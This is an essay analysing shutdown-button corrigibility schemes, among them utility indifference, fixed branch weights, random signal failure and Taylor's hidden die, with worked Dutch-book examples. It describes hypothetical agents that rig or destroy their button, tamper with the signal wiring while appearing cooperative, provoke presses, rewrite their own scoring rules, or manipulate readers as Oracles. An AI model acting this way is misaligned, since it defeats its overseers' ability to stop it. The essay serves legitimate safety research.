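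Another of Armstrong's posts, *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events*, describes how such an agent would behave before and after the event it considers impossible. If it had been in charge of President Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home. After the assassination, it would have dismissed the films as fakes and the body as a double's. But as its attempts to expose the conspiracy kept failing, it would come to expect more evidence of an assassination, and its predictions would approach everyone else's. It might eventually accept a miracle as the explanation, such as Oswald missing just as the president's head exploded from natural causes. Armstrong sees this as a problem for using a false belief to control an agent forever, because the agent may end up behaving almost normally.

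A shutdown button has to work much sooner than that. An agent that thinks a press is impossible might blame the signal on faulty wiring and carry on, so it needs a separate rule that stops it. An agent with a constant reward in the pressed branch can go wrong in a similar way without any false belief. Even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that someone has pressed the button, its actions can change its score only if nobody has. It therefore acts as if the signal were a false alarm, even though it knows the signal is almost certainly real.

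The compensated agent avoids this problem because its utility function defines a press by what the agent observes. Once the agent makes that observation, it is in the pressed branch and follows U_S, whatever caused the signal.

### Editing the world model or the utility function

*Utility vs Probability* favours changing the agent's utilities because false beliefs are dangerous and "may not be stable". An agent that keeps learning may discover the error or draw other false conclusions from it.

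Holtman's design avoids much of this danger by using two models. The agent learns as accurate a model of its surroundings as it can. It then builds a separate planning model with a deliberate error, finds the best action there, and performs that action in the real world. In the version with an emergency stop button, people in the planning model can press the button, but the press doesn't stop the agent, so the planner has no direct reason to guard the button. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing after a press. New evidence improves the learned model without removing the error, because the agent leaves out the stopping mechanism every time it plans. The design answers the worry about stability for a system with separate models, but it is harder to apply to a system whose beliefs and plans aren't separate.

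Changing the agent's utility has its own stability problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent could delete its correction term without gaining or losing any expected reward, so it has no reason to keep the term. They suggest subtracting slightly less than full compensation requires, which would make the term worth keeping. With a shutdown button, however, any surplus in the pressed branch would give the agent a small reason to want the button pressed.

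Holtman argues for editing the world model mainly because people can understand the result more easily. He compares two versions of an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. One has a balancing term in its reward, and the other plans in a counterfactual world. He finds that they behave identically, but the balancing term required dense proofs, whereas a diagram of the planning world shows directly that the future signal from the terminal can't affect the agent's reward.

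The people in the planning world have a terminal that doesn't work. In Holtman's simulations they end up attacking the agent, which changes how the real agent behaves. Moving the counterfactual into the reward wouldn't prevent this, because an agent built that way behaves identically.

Conversely, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a utility function that gives the agent utility only when a rare event occurs, and so roughly reproduces an intervention on the button without changing the agent's beliefs.

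Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also puts the counterfactual into the reward. The agent can refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for each action is the value it predicts if it takes that action and refuses updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In Hudson's grid-world example, the agent walks straight to its target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, rather than detouring to a button that blocks requests. It accepts a request if one comes. The agent can know that it may be shut down on the way, because the assumption that it won't be is only in its reward.

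How an agent bets depends more on the content of the counterfactual than on where the designers put it. Suppose a contract charges the agent when someone asks it to shut down. Requests still occur in Holtman's planning model and in Hudson's predicted values, but they have no effect on the agent. If its goal counts money, either agent will weigh the charge at roughly the true odds. If the contract instead charges the agent only when it actually stops working, both agents will accept it at any odds, because that never happens in either calculation.

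## Fixed weights on the two branches: arbitrage and sure loss

A compensated agent gives the pressed branch a weight of zero, so it ignores whatever it stands to lose there. An obvious repair is to choose a positive weight w and keep it fixed, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then scores an action a as

(1 − w) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + w × E[U_S | pressed; a].

Arbital calls this "naive utility mixing" and uses w = 0.25. An action that only makes a press more or less likely changes neither expectation, and w is fixed, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with the button. The agent also has some reason to prepare for a press. On the construction site, an agent with w = 0.25 will write the software that halts the machines safely if doing so saves more than 3 units in the pressed branch for each unit it loses in the other.

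### The betting rule

The usual rule for a branch weight w applies. If U_N and U_S value the stake equally, the agent accepts a side bet that pays g without a press and loses l after one when

(1 − w) × g > w × l.

With w = 0.25, the agent will risk up to 3 units to win 1 when betting against a press. If the true probability of a press is 0.9, it should risk no more than a ninth of a unit. Offered a bet that wins 1 unit without a press and loses 2.9 after one, the agent calculates an expected gain of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2.9 = +0.025 and accepts. Under the true probability, the expected result is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2.9 = −2.51.

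The agent can also err in the other direction. It gives the same score, +0.025, to a contract that costs 1 without a press and pays 3.1 after one, which is a bad bet when presses are rare.

| True probability of a press | Average of +1 without a press, −2.9 after one | Average of −1 without a press, +3.1 after one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.805 | −0.795 |
| 0.25 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 0.50 | −0.95 | +1.05 |
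| 0.90 | −2.51 | +2.69 |

An agent with fixed weights may buy far too much insurance against shutdown, whereas the compensated agent refuses all of it. If the shutdown button has a 1 per cent chance of being pressed, a policy that pays $50,000 after a press is worth $500, but the agent with fixed weights will pay up to $12,500 for it.

Prices are easiest to compare using a ticket that pays 1 after a press and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected value is p, but the agent values it at w, so the agent loses at most the difference, on average, on each ticket it buys or sells. When p is 0.9, that is 0.65 a ticket, compared with 0.9 for a compensated agent that sells tickets for almost nothing. The fixed weight also rules out the bet of a million paperclips against one, since the agent requires at least a third of a unit for each unit it risks. But the weight doesn't limit how many tickets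 the agent trades, so its total loss still depends on its budget.

A more recent proposal, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), has a similar gap. It describes an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of running for a longer or shorter time. Whatever weights the agent gives to the different lengths, they won't follow the true odds, and a bet on when it will be shut down can exploit the difference.

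### Bad bets, arbitrage and Dutch books

A bad bet loses on average, but it can win any one time. Whoever offers the bet at 1 against 2.9 pays out one time in ten, and needs to know beforehand that p is well above 0.25.

A dealer can arbitrage without such knowledge if a compensated agent and a fixed-weight agent price the same ticket differently. Suppose the ticket pays 1 if the programmers press the button. The compensated agent will sell it for 0.01, because it keeps the 0.01 if there is no press and doesn't count what it owes if there is one. The fixed-weight agent values the ticket at 0.25, so it will buy it for 0.24. The dealer keeps the difference of 0.23. If the programmers press the button, the dealer collects 1 from the compensated agent and passes it to the fixed-weight agent. The dealer's only risk is that the compensated agent can't pay.

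Neither agent is certain to lose on its own, but a company that runs both loses 0.23 on every ticket, whatever its programmers do. If they press the button, the compensated agent loses 0.99 and the fixed-weight agent gains 0.76. If they don't, the compensated agent gains 0.01 and the fixed-weight agent loses 0.24. Giving all its agents the same w would stop this trade between them, but the dealer could still buy from outsiders. For example, if an insurer sells cover against a press for 0.10, the dealer can buy it and resell it to the fixed-weight agent for 0.24. A human buyer might become suspicious of a dealer with so many tickets to sell, but the agent's price stays at 0.25 until its money runs out.

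A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side, even though each bet looks fair to the loser. William Talbott's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2008 supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple case. Someone with a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation will pay $1.02 for two tickets, one on each, of which exactly one pays $1.

The fixed-weight agent doesn't make this mistake. It values a ticket on a press at 0.25 and a ticket on no press at 0.75, which add up to 1. Its price for any other event A is

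(1 − w) × P(A | not pressed) + w × P(A | pressed),

and prices built this way obey all the axioms of probability. According to a theorem that Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, which the encyclopedia's main entry on the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, explains, no finite set of bets at such prices can guarantee a loss. At any one moment, then, the agent bets like a person with consistent beliefs who is wrong about p. If it takes both contracts in the table above, it breaks even without a press and gains 0.2 after one.

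### A sure loss across time

Arbital's formula applies the same two weights at every moment before a press, while the expectations inside it are updated with the latest information. An agent built this way resets w to 0.25 after each observation. Arbital warns that treating one probability as fixed could disrupt Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency, the agreement between an agent's plans and its later choices. An argument by the philosopher David Lewis, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973, shows how to turn that inconsistency into a sure loss.

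Let H be a warning, such as an emergency meeting of the programmers. It has probability 0.9 if a press is coming and 0.1 if not. With w = 0.25, the agent's price for H is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Its price for H and a press together is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so its price for a press given H is 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. But after seeing H, it resets w to 0.25 and so prices a press at 0.25.

A bookmaker who knows this begins by selling the agent three tickets:

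1. For 0.225, a ticket that pays 1 if both the warning and the press occur.
2. For 0.525, a ticket that pays 0.75 if the warning does not occur. The price is 0.75 × 0.7.
3. For 0.15, a ticket that pays 0.5 if the warning occurs. The price is 0.5 × 0.3.

The agent has now spent 0.90. If the warning occurs, the bookmaker buys a fourth ticket from the agent for 0.25, and the agent must pay the bookmaker 1 if the button is pressed.

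| | No warning | Warning, then a press | Warning, then no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first three tickets | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Ticket 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Ticket 2 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket 3 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Ticket 4, price less payout | no trade | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Agent's total | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Each trade is exactly fair at the agent's prices at the time, so the bookmaker can get the agent to accept it by adding a tiny payment. The first two tickets are together a bet on the press at a price of 0.75, refunded if there is no warning. After a warning, the agent sells that bet back for 0.25 and so loses 0.5. The third ticket spreads this loss over all the cases, so the agent ends up (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.3 = 0.15 worse off whether or not the warning comes.

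This calculation doesn't depend on the true probability of a press. Even if 0.25 is exactly right at the start, the agent loses because it fails to raise the figure to 0.75 when the warning arrives. If no warning comes, its price for a press should fall to 0.025/0.7, or about 0.036, but it resets to 0.25, and the reverse set of trades costs it another 0.15.

The bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will change its prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bas van Fraassen's objection that someone with no fixed plan for departing from the usual updating rule can't be trapped this way. That is a good defence for most people, but the resetting agent's plan is part of its design, and anyone who knows the design can work out its later prices. The possible observations also must not overlap, and Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that this condition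 is essential. "Warning" and "no warning" satisfy this condition.

The compensated agent escapes this book, because its price for a press is zero both before and after the warning.

The designers can protect the fixed-weight agent by having it choose a complete plan at the start, including what to do after a warning, and applying w only once, to the plan as a whole. The plan's score still doesn't depend on the probability of a press. When the agent carries out the plan, it acts as if its price for a bet on a press rose from 0.25 to 0.75 after a warning, and the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit. But the agent's bets can still be bad, because these prices can be far from the true probabilities, which might be 0.9 at the start and nearly 0.99 after the warning.

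### Whether foresight prevents the loss

A Dutch book across time resembles a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one until it has what it started with, minus some money. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean charges a job candidate a fee for each swap of contracts. The candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and so accepts each swap and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

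In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) discusses what he calls the "foresight response", a common reply that the victim would see the loss coming and refuse to trade. The resetting agent could do this, because before buying anything it can work out that after a warning it will sell for 0.25 what it now values at 0.75. It adds up all four trades, finds a net loss of 0.15 in every case, and declines the first three tickets. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the general point that an agent that cares about the net result of all its bets needn't accept every bet that looks fair on its own.

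Even if the agent declines the tickets, it will still sell tickets on the press for 0.25 if a warning comes. Judged by its weights at the start, such a sale loses 0.5, and the chance of a warning is 0.3, so the agent expects to lose 0.15. The bookmaker can therefore offer to stay away in return for 0.14. An agent with foresight pays, and is 0.14 poorer whether or not a warning comes. An agent that never looked ahead would see no reason to pay. Schwarz notes that the objection about net results doesn't seem to arise for arguments about updating, and credits this to work by Skyrms in 1993.

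If the agent could bind itself for free, it could avoid paying by rewriting its scoring rule so that the weight rises to 0.75 after a warning. An agent that can modify itself therefore has a reason to discard the rule its designers gave it. Arbital describes a similar instability in compensated agents. If the correction term changes over time and the utility function doesn't allow for this in advance, the agent won't approve of its future versions, because they will use a different term.

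An early online discussion of indifference raised the same issue. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it does or does not have a backup copy. It values being stopped at 2 if it has a backup and 0 if it doesn't, and it values carrying on at 2 in either case. Adding 1 to the value of being stopped makes the two options equal on average. If the agent then learns that it has no backup, being stopped is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 2, so it is no longer indifferent. Its designers could recalculate the correction whenever the agent learned something, but one participant objected that its utilities would then be inconsistent over time and others could use it as a money pump.

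Another participant disagreed, arguing that a money pump needs repeated cycles and an agent that has been switched off doesn't trade. The participant gave the example of a woman who has no use for toys, sells them, and buys them back after becoming pregnant, which isn't irrational if she didn't know she would become pregnant. The objector replied that a better comparison would be someone who could switch the pregnancy on and off and trade toys with her each time, because whoever controls the agent's information can keep changing its correction. The two eventually narrowed their disagreement, because Armstrong's separate correction for each possible history leaves the utility function unchanged.

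The trades with the warning show that one predictable change in price is enough, without any repetition. They also show how the woman with the toys differs from the resetting agent. Before her pregnancy, she can already say what toys would be worth to her if she had children, and she keeps to that valuation when she has them. Before any warning, the resetting agent values a ticket on the press at 0.75 if a warning comes, but it values the ticket at 0.25 once the warning has come.

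The agent may never meet a bookmaker, and one who made the opposite trades would give it a sure gain of 0.15. But ordinary business can expose the same fault. Suppose the agent pays $22,500 at the start for a contract that provides a $100,000 clean-up if a warning and then a press occur. If the warning comes, the agent will sell the contract for anything above $25,000, although under its original plan the contract would then be worth $75,000. By the agent's initial weights, buying the contract and selling it for $25,000 after a warning has an expected loss of $15,000.

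### Setting the weight to the true probability

Bad side bets disappear if w equals p. But if w simply follows p as the agent's actions change it, the formula becomes ordinary expected utility again, and the agent regains its motive to block the button or press it. Two AI researchers, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, considered a compromise, the "stable action" rule. The agent compares its actions as if the chance of a press were fixed at some value q, but q has to be correct for the action it chooses. An action a\* is stable if both conditions hold:

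- a\* has the highest score of all available actions when w = q.
- The probability of a press, if the agent takes a\*, is q.

When the agent can't affect the button, q equals p and the agent bets sensibly. When it can, it may do better by arranging for the button to be pressed when the news is bad, as an outcome pump does. A commenter on *double indifference is better indifference*, a forum post about agents whose goals can change, describes an agent with w = 1/2 that will receive between one and ten units of resources, with each number equally likely. If the agent presses its button only when it gets ten, it counts a one-in-ten outcome as if it happened half the time.

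Arbital uses the same trick to show that there may be no stable action. In its example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth, and the programmers have a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button whether or not it hits. Suppose that a strike lowers both U_N and U_S by 1 unit and that nothing else affects either. The agent can leave the button alone, or grab it and commit itself to one of two plans.

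| Plan | Score at weight q | True chance of a press | Best plan if q equals that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | −0.99 | 0.10 | Press only if the asteroid hits |
| Press only if the asteroid hits | −q | 0.99 | Press only if it misses |
| Press only if it misses | −(1 − q) | 0.01 | Press only if the asteroid hits |

At q = 0.10, pressing only after a strike puts the strike entirely in the pressed branch, so the agent scores the strike as a 10 per cent risk. But under that plan, the true chance of a press is 99 per cent. Once q rises to 0.99, the agent does better to put the strike in the unpressed branch, which now has a weight of just 0.01. It therefore plans to press only after a miss, the chance of a press falls to 1 per cent, and the first plan looks better again. The agent switches endlessly between the two plans, neither of which affects the asteroid.

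The example works only if a strike is bad in both branches. If U_S did not depend on whether a strike occurred, pressing only after a strike would score zero at every q. The plan would be stable at q = 0.99, and the agent would press its own button if the asteroid hit.

A stable solution always exists if the agent can choose at random. The forum post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes Olah's idea, proves this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that games have equilibria. In the asteroid case, the agent can toss a fair coin to decide between the last two plans. The chance of a press is then 0.5, and both plans score −0.5. This policy is stable, but the agent treats a near-certain disaster as an even chance. Olah and Taylor's full proposal replaces conditioning on the press with an intervention, so the agent gains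 nothing by tying the button to the asteroid.

Stability can cause losses even without an asteroid. The post describes a game in which the agent has four actions. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody presses the button, and a reward for shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press | Utility it really gets |
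|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 9 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, no press follows, and with no press it would rather have made 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, a press follows, and with a press it would rather have shut down. The only stable policy is an even mixture of the two. At q = 0.5 each scores 5, ahead of 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The agent then leaves the button alone, as intended, but it gets 0 every time, the worst result in the game, because making paperclips always leads to a press and shutting down never does.

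Stable policies can also be hard to find. In a ten-step version, the programmers press the button after the eighth paperclip. The agent's utility is again the number of paperclips it makes if the button isn't pressed, and otherwise the number of steps it spends shut down. The post suggests making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then stopping, which scores 5. A reply points out that, with q at one half, the agent could make eight, stop if it sees a press and otherwise make two more, which scores 6. The discussion then arrives at a different mixture, in which with probability 5/9 the agent makes paperclips until it sees a press, and with probability 4/9 it shuts down at once. The agent scores this policy at about 5.6, but its real expected utility is about 1.1.

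Another commenter shows that the rule makes the agent ignore warnings. Suppose the programmers will press the button if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. The paperclip is useful only if the button is pressed, and the staple only if it isn't, so the agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But under the rule, the agent treats the press as unrelated to anything it has seen, so it always makes whichever object is worth more. A reply defends this behavior as what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button. The commenter wanted an agent that would notice people reaching for the button and limit the damage, without trying to influence them. The agent's bets support the commenter, because after seeing heads it would still accept a contract that pays 1.1 if the button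 isn't pressed and costs 1 if it is, and would be certain to lose 1.

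## Letting the shutdown signal fail at random: the bet moves to the signal

An agent that conditions on an unpressed button can accept bad bets, and it can often also choose which futures end in a press. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, described a compensated agent that buys a lottery ticket and builds a device to press the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The agent evaluates this plan only over the futures in which the button stays unpressed. The ticket wins in all of them, so the agent treats the win as certain.

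Suppose the ticket costs $1 and has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. On its own, it loses 90 cents on average, so the agent would not buy it. With the device attached, the agent's score for the purchase rises to $999,999. In reality, the ticket almost always loses, and the agent causes its own shutdown.

Such a device is an outcome pump, which ties the button to bad news so that the agent scores its plan as if the bad news could not happen. Soares and colleagues work through a smaller example, in which U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin scores 5, while building a tiny arm that presses the button after tails scores 10. They call this "managing the news", a phrase they take from David Lewis. The agent would also dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads, and if its programmers tended to shut it down after very good news, it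 would have a reason to change the programmers. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do damage after every disappointment to provoke someone into pressing it.

The pump and the side bet both exploit the agent's disregard for losses in the branch where the button is pressed. A side bet moves money out of that branch and, by definition, doesn't affect when the button is pressed. The pump needs nobody to offer strange odds, since the lottery tickets are sold at the usual price and the prizes stay the same. It instead causes the button to be pressed in the futures where the ticket loses, so the agent ignores those losses. A design might therefore stop the pump and still let the agent accept bad side bets.

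### Armstrong's random event

A commenter raised almost the same objection in 2010 under Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. The commenter imagined being indifferent to dying and playing a lottery in which players lose 1 unit with probability 0.99 and win 99 with probability 0.01. The expected value of playing is 0. But a player who commits to suicide after a loss survives only after a win, so playing appears to be worth 99.

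Armstrong answered that his agent is indifferent to the result of a quantum measurement, X, rather than to its own destruction in general. An observer's button starts the measurement, which gives 1 with a probability very close to 1 and otherwise gives 0, and the explosives go off only if the result is 1. The correction compares only futures with the same history up to X. If an agent loses the lottery and then triggers the detonator, it has lost the lottery whichever result X gives. The correction therefore gives it the utility it would have had if it had lost and survived. The commenter withdrew the objection.

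The small chance of failure makes the counterfactual easy to define. Armstrong points out that "act as if there were no explosives" is complicated because it is unclear which future without an explosion corresponds to which future with one. "Act as if X = 1 were the same as X = 0" is simple, provided both results are possible. The designers can then make the explosives as reliable as they like, short of certainty, without affecting the agent's plans.

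### The distribution the agent acts on

Fallenstein put a version of this idea into the three-step model. The agent now observes whether anyone has pressed the button, whether the shutdown signal works, and whatever else there is to see. The signal fails with probability ε, for example 10⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever the agent does and whatever else happens. The agent maximizes U_N if nobody presses the button or if the signal fails. Only when there is a press and the signal works does it switch to U_S, with the correction term

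E[U_N | pressed, signal fails; a] − E[U_S | pressed, signal works; a].

Let p again be the probability of a press after action a. The agent's score is the sum of three parts:

1. Futures without a press contribute (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a].
2. Futures with a press and a failed signal contribute p × ε × E[U_N | pressed, signal fails; a].
3. Futures with a press and a working signal contribute p × (1 − ε) × E[U_N | pressed, signal fails; a], because the correction cancels U_S and puts this expectation in its place.

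The last two parts add up to p times the same expectation, which gives

E[U; a] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + p × E[U_N | pressed, signal fails; a].

The agent thus behaves like a maximizer of U_N with a distorted probability distribution. This distribution gives zero probability to the case in which there is a press and the signal works, and scales up the probability of the case in which the signal fails to make up the difference. With p = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

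| Case | True probability | Weight in the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pressed, signal fails | 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 0.1 |
| Pressed, signal works | almost 0.1 | 0 |

A commenter on Armstrong's post had already pointed out that designers could get the same effect by changing the agent's prior instead of its utilities.

### Bets on the press

The total weight on a press is now p, the true figure, and this repairs a good deal. Take any event A that doesn't depend on the signal, such as the lottery ticket winning. Given a press, A is equally likely whether the signal works or fails, so the agent's weight for A is

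(1 − p) × P(A | not pressed) + p × P(A | pressed) = P(A).

The agent puts the chance of a winning ticket at one in ten million with or without the device, so it has no reason to build the device. Fallenstein could not see how to build a money pump against this design, but was unsure whether anyone could prove that none exists. The calculation rules out a money pump for any event independent of the signal.

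The agent also values side bets on the press correctly. If a contract pays g without a press and costs l after one, it changes the score by (1 − p) × g − p × l, which is its ordinary expected value. The agent therefore judges the sealed paperclip bet at the true odds, and it will pay a fair price for insurance that pays out on a press.

This holds only if the contract depends on the press itself. If the agent loses the million paperclips only when it actually shuts down, the entire loss falls in the case deleted from its calculation, and it accepts the bet at any odds. The lender who adds a $500,000 fee for a shutdown can still attract the agent by making the fee due only once the agent has stopped. The agent also won't spend anything on software that brings heavy machinery to a safe halt, since the halt matters only after a signal that works. Fallenstein's formula therefore lacks the advantage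 that Soares and colleagues credit to Armstrong's version.

### The businessperson's deal

A bet on the signal shows the full distortion. Fallenstein imagines that the agent, knowing how far its weights differ from other people's probabilities, offers a businessperson a bet. The agent will make sure that someone or something presses its shutdown button. If the signal then works, the agent will give the businessperson everything it owns. If the signal fails, the businessperson will give the agent everything they own, which is ten times as much.

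The businessperson sees one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of losing and accepts. The button goes down, the signal works, and the agent's money is gone.

Say the agent has $200,000 and the businessperson $2 million. By the true probabilities, the agent loses practically the whole $200,000. By its own score it gains $2 million, because once a press is certain, all the weight lies on the case in which the signal fails. The ten-to-one ratio only makes the offer look tempting. For any contract that pays G if there is a press and the signal fails, and costs L if there is a press and the signal works, two values matter:

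- The true expected value is p × (ε × G − (1 − ε) × L).
- The change in the agent's score is p × G.

L does not appear in the score, so the agent would stake the $200,000 to win a single cent. It would bet at any odds that the signal will fail, just as the compensated agent would bet at any odds that the button will not be pressed.

Once the agent has signed the contract, the factor p in the score also gives it a motive to bring about the press, which is the kind of motive indifference was supposed to remove. The deal is worth $100,000 to the agent if the chance of a press is 5 per cent and $2 million if the press is certain, so the agent would give up as much as $1.9 million to make it certain. Strictly, this makes the deal more than a side bet. A contract on the signal that did not affect p would be a side bet, and the agent would accept that at any odds too.

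In his 2010 reply to the lottery objection, Armstrong noted that a reward promised for X = 0 adds to the agent's utility even if X = 1, while a reward promised for X = 1 adds nothing. He meant this to reassure readers that promises made before the measurement could not break the indifference. But the same arithmetic describes the agent's side of the contract if the second reward is replaced with a debt, which subtracts nothing from the agent's utility.

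A less reliable signal would hardly help. If it failed once in a hundred times, the deal would still lose $178,000 on average and the agent would want it just as much, while the shutdown button would be less reliable. Forbidding the agent to bet on its signal would stop the businessperson, but it wouldn't prevent the loan with a fee for an actual shutdown, which is effectively a more ordinary form of the same bet.

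### What independence secures

The repair works only if the agent cannot influence the random event. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Fallenstein shows that the outcome pump returns when the agent can rig the signal. The agent makes sure the button is pressed and arranges for the signal to fail only if its lottery ticket wins. Since the agent's score counts only the cases where the signal fails, the agent again treats the win as certain.

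The agent can carry out this plan without sabotage, because the signal already has a tiny chance of failing. The agent only has to remove that chance after a losing draw, for instance by connecting a backup wire. Programmers who see it improving the wiring of its own shutdown button might think it is being cooperative.

An unriggable event can still cause trouble if it is correlated with something the agent cares about. For example, an agent might run a farm during a drought and have a shutdown signal that fails only in thunderstorms. The agent can't influence the weather, but if it presses its button, its score counts only the futures in which the signal fails, and it is raining in all of those. So it would press the button to end the drought. Fallenstein's assumption excludes this case because it requires the signal's chance of failure to be the same whatever else is true.

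Armstrong's 2010 paper recommends a quantum measurement with a constant probability. In the forum discussion, he thought an agent would need "superscience" to manipulate it. That is a reasonable view of the measurement itself, but an agent could more easily tamper with the wires and switches around it.

### Planning for the rare case

Independence constrains only what comes before the signal fails. The failure can still have consequences, and the agent plans as if every press led to them. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an AI that ignored the explosives would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have a second button or could telephone the power plant. Suppose U_N is worth 10 without a press, and 4 if the programmers press the button, see that nothing happens and cut the electricity. If p is the probability of a press, the agent's score is 10 − 6p, so it has a reason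 to keep the programmers from pressing the button. Although the agent is indifferent to whether the signal works, it is indifferent to the press only if a failed signal changes nothing else.

A later design relies on this focus on a rare case. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which might use its answers to manipulate its readers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The Oracle earns a reward only for hidden answers, so it answers every question as if nobody will read the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

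A test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result: a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. With training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it kept predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction.

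The network's error is harmless as long as users know which question it is answering. But the Oracle would sacrifice any amount of accuracy in the published answers for a slight improvement in the hidden ones, just as the agent in the businessperson's deal gives up everything in the usual case for a gain in the rare one. What people do in the rare case also matters to both the Oracle and the agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to a second Oracle after the system hides the first one's answer, because the first Oracle might expect this and predict what would happen if people read the second Oracle's answer.

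### When a press is impossible

Fallenstein's correction term averages U_N over futures with a press and a failed signal. If an action makes a press impossible, for example by destroying the button, there are no such futures, and the formula again divides zero by zero. Fallenstein therefore considered a variant in which the rare event reverses the message instead of blocking it. A press normally sends the command to shut down, but with probability ε the command arrives only if nobody has pressed the button. Whatever the agent does, the command then has some chance of arriving and some chance of not arriving. A single correction makes the two cases equal in value, and the agent's score becomes

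E[U_N | no command arrives; a].

The businessperson can still make the deal. If a press is certain, the command can fail to arrive only through a reversal, so the agent treats the reversal as certain and bets everything on it. The press has to be extremely certain, though. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the button stays up, then the button stays up in almost all the futures without a command. The agent would still sign, because it never counts the loss, but it would expect to gain almost nothing.

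The variant also brings back the problems that the random signal had solved. When the chance of a press is 0.1, only about one in 10¹⁰¹ of the futures without a command contains a press, so the agent will again bet against a press at almost any odds. The lottery device also works again, because a winning ticket with no press has a probability of about one in ten million, while a losing ticket with a press and a reversed message has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nearly every future without a command therefore contains a win. A simpler way to avoid dividing by zero is to keep the original formula and leave out its second term whenever p is zero, since that term would have no weight anyway.

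## Cutting the button from its causes, or asking what a default policy would have led to

Fallenstein's random signal lets people press the button as usual but very occasionally blocks the effect of pressing it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor described a design in which chance acts on the button itself. Outcome pumps don't work on this design, but the agent misjudges the value of any bet that depends on both the button and people's reasons for pressing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual can value such bets correctly, but the button no longer controls an agent built that way.

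### A die that overrides the button

In Taylor's setup, the button can go down at only one moment. A three-sided die decides whether a hidden mechanism interferes:

- With a tiny probability ε, the mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes.
- With the same probability ε, it forces the button down, even if nobody touches it.
- Otherwise it does nothing, and the button responds to pushing in the normal way.

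The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is (1 − w) × U_N if the mechanism holds the button up, w × U_S if the mechanism forces it down, and zero in the ordinary case. Taylor writes q for the weight on the unpressed branch, so w = 1 − q. The score of an action a is therefore

ε × ((1 − w) × E[U_N | held up; a] + w × E[U_S | forced down; a]).

The factor ε multiplies every action's score, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices, however small it is.

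The die has no connection with accidents, failed tests or the operators' opinion of the agent. Futures in which the mechanism holds the button up therefore contain all of these in their usual proportions. The die works like the randomizing device that sets a barometer's needle, which tells an observer nothing about the air pressure. Whatever normally follows from the button's position still follows. Caring only about the rare cases thus amounts to scoring actions by intervention:

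(1 − w) × E[U_N | do(not pressed); a] + w × E[U_S | do(pressed); a].

If the agent sees the button is up, it knows the mechanism hasn't forced the button down. Its actions can now affect its utility only if the mechanism is holding the button up, so it maximizes U_N. If it sees the button go down, it maximizes U_S for the same reason. It can't distinguish a forced press from a real one, so it obeys both. Before it sees the button, it gathers resources that would help with either goal and puts off important decisions. It has no reason to push or guard the button, because it cares only about cases where the mechanism sets the button's position, and pushing makes no difference in those.

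The die has to stay hidden from the agent, because if the agent could open the casing and find that the mechanism was inactive, its utility would be zero whatever it did, and it would have no reason to obey the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more general version, which rewards the agent only if one of two events occurs. The agent can't influence either event, and one can occur only if the button is pressed, the other only if it isn't. To rule out the problem with the die, their definition requires that the agent can never exclude both events, whatever it has seen.

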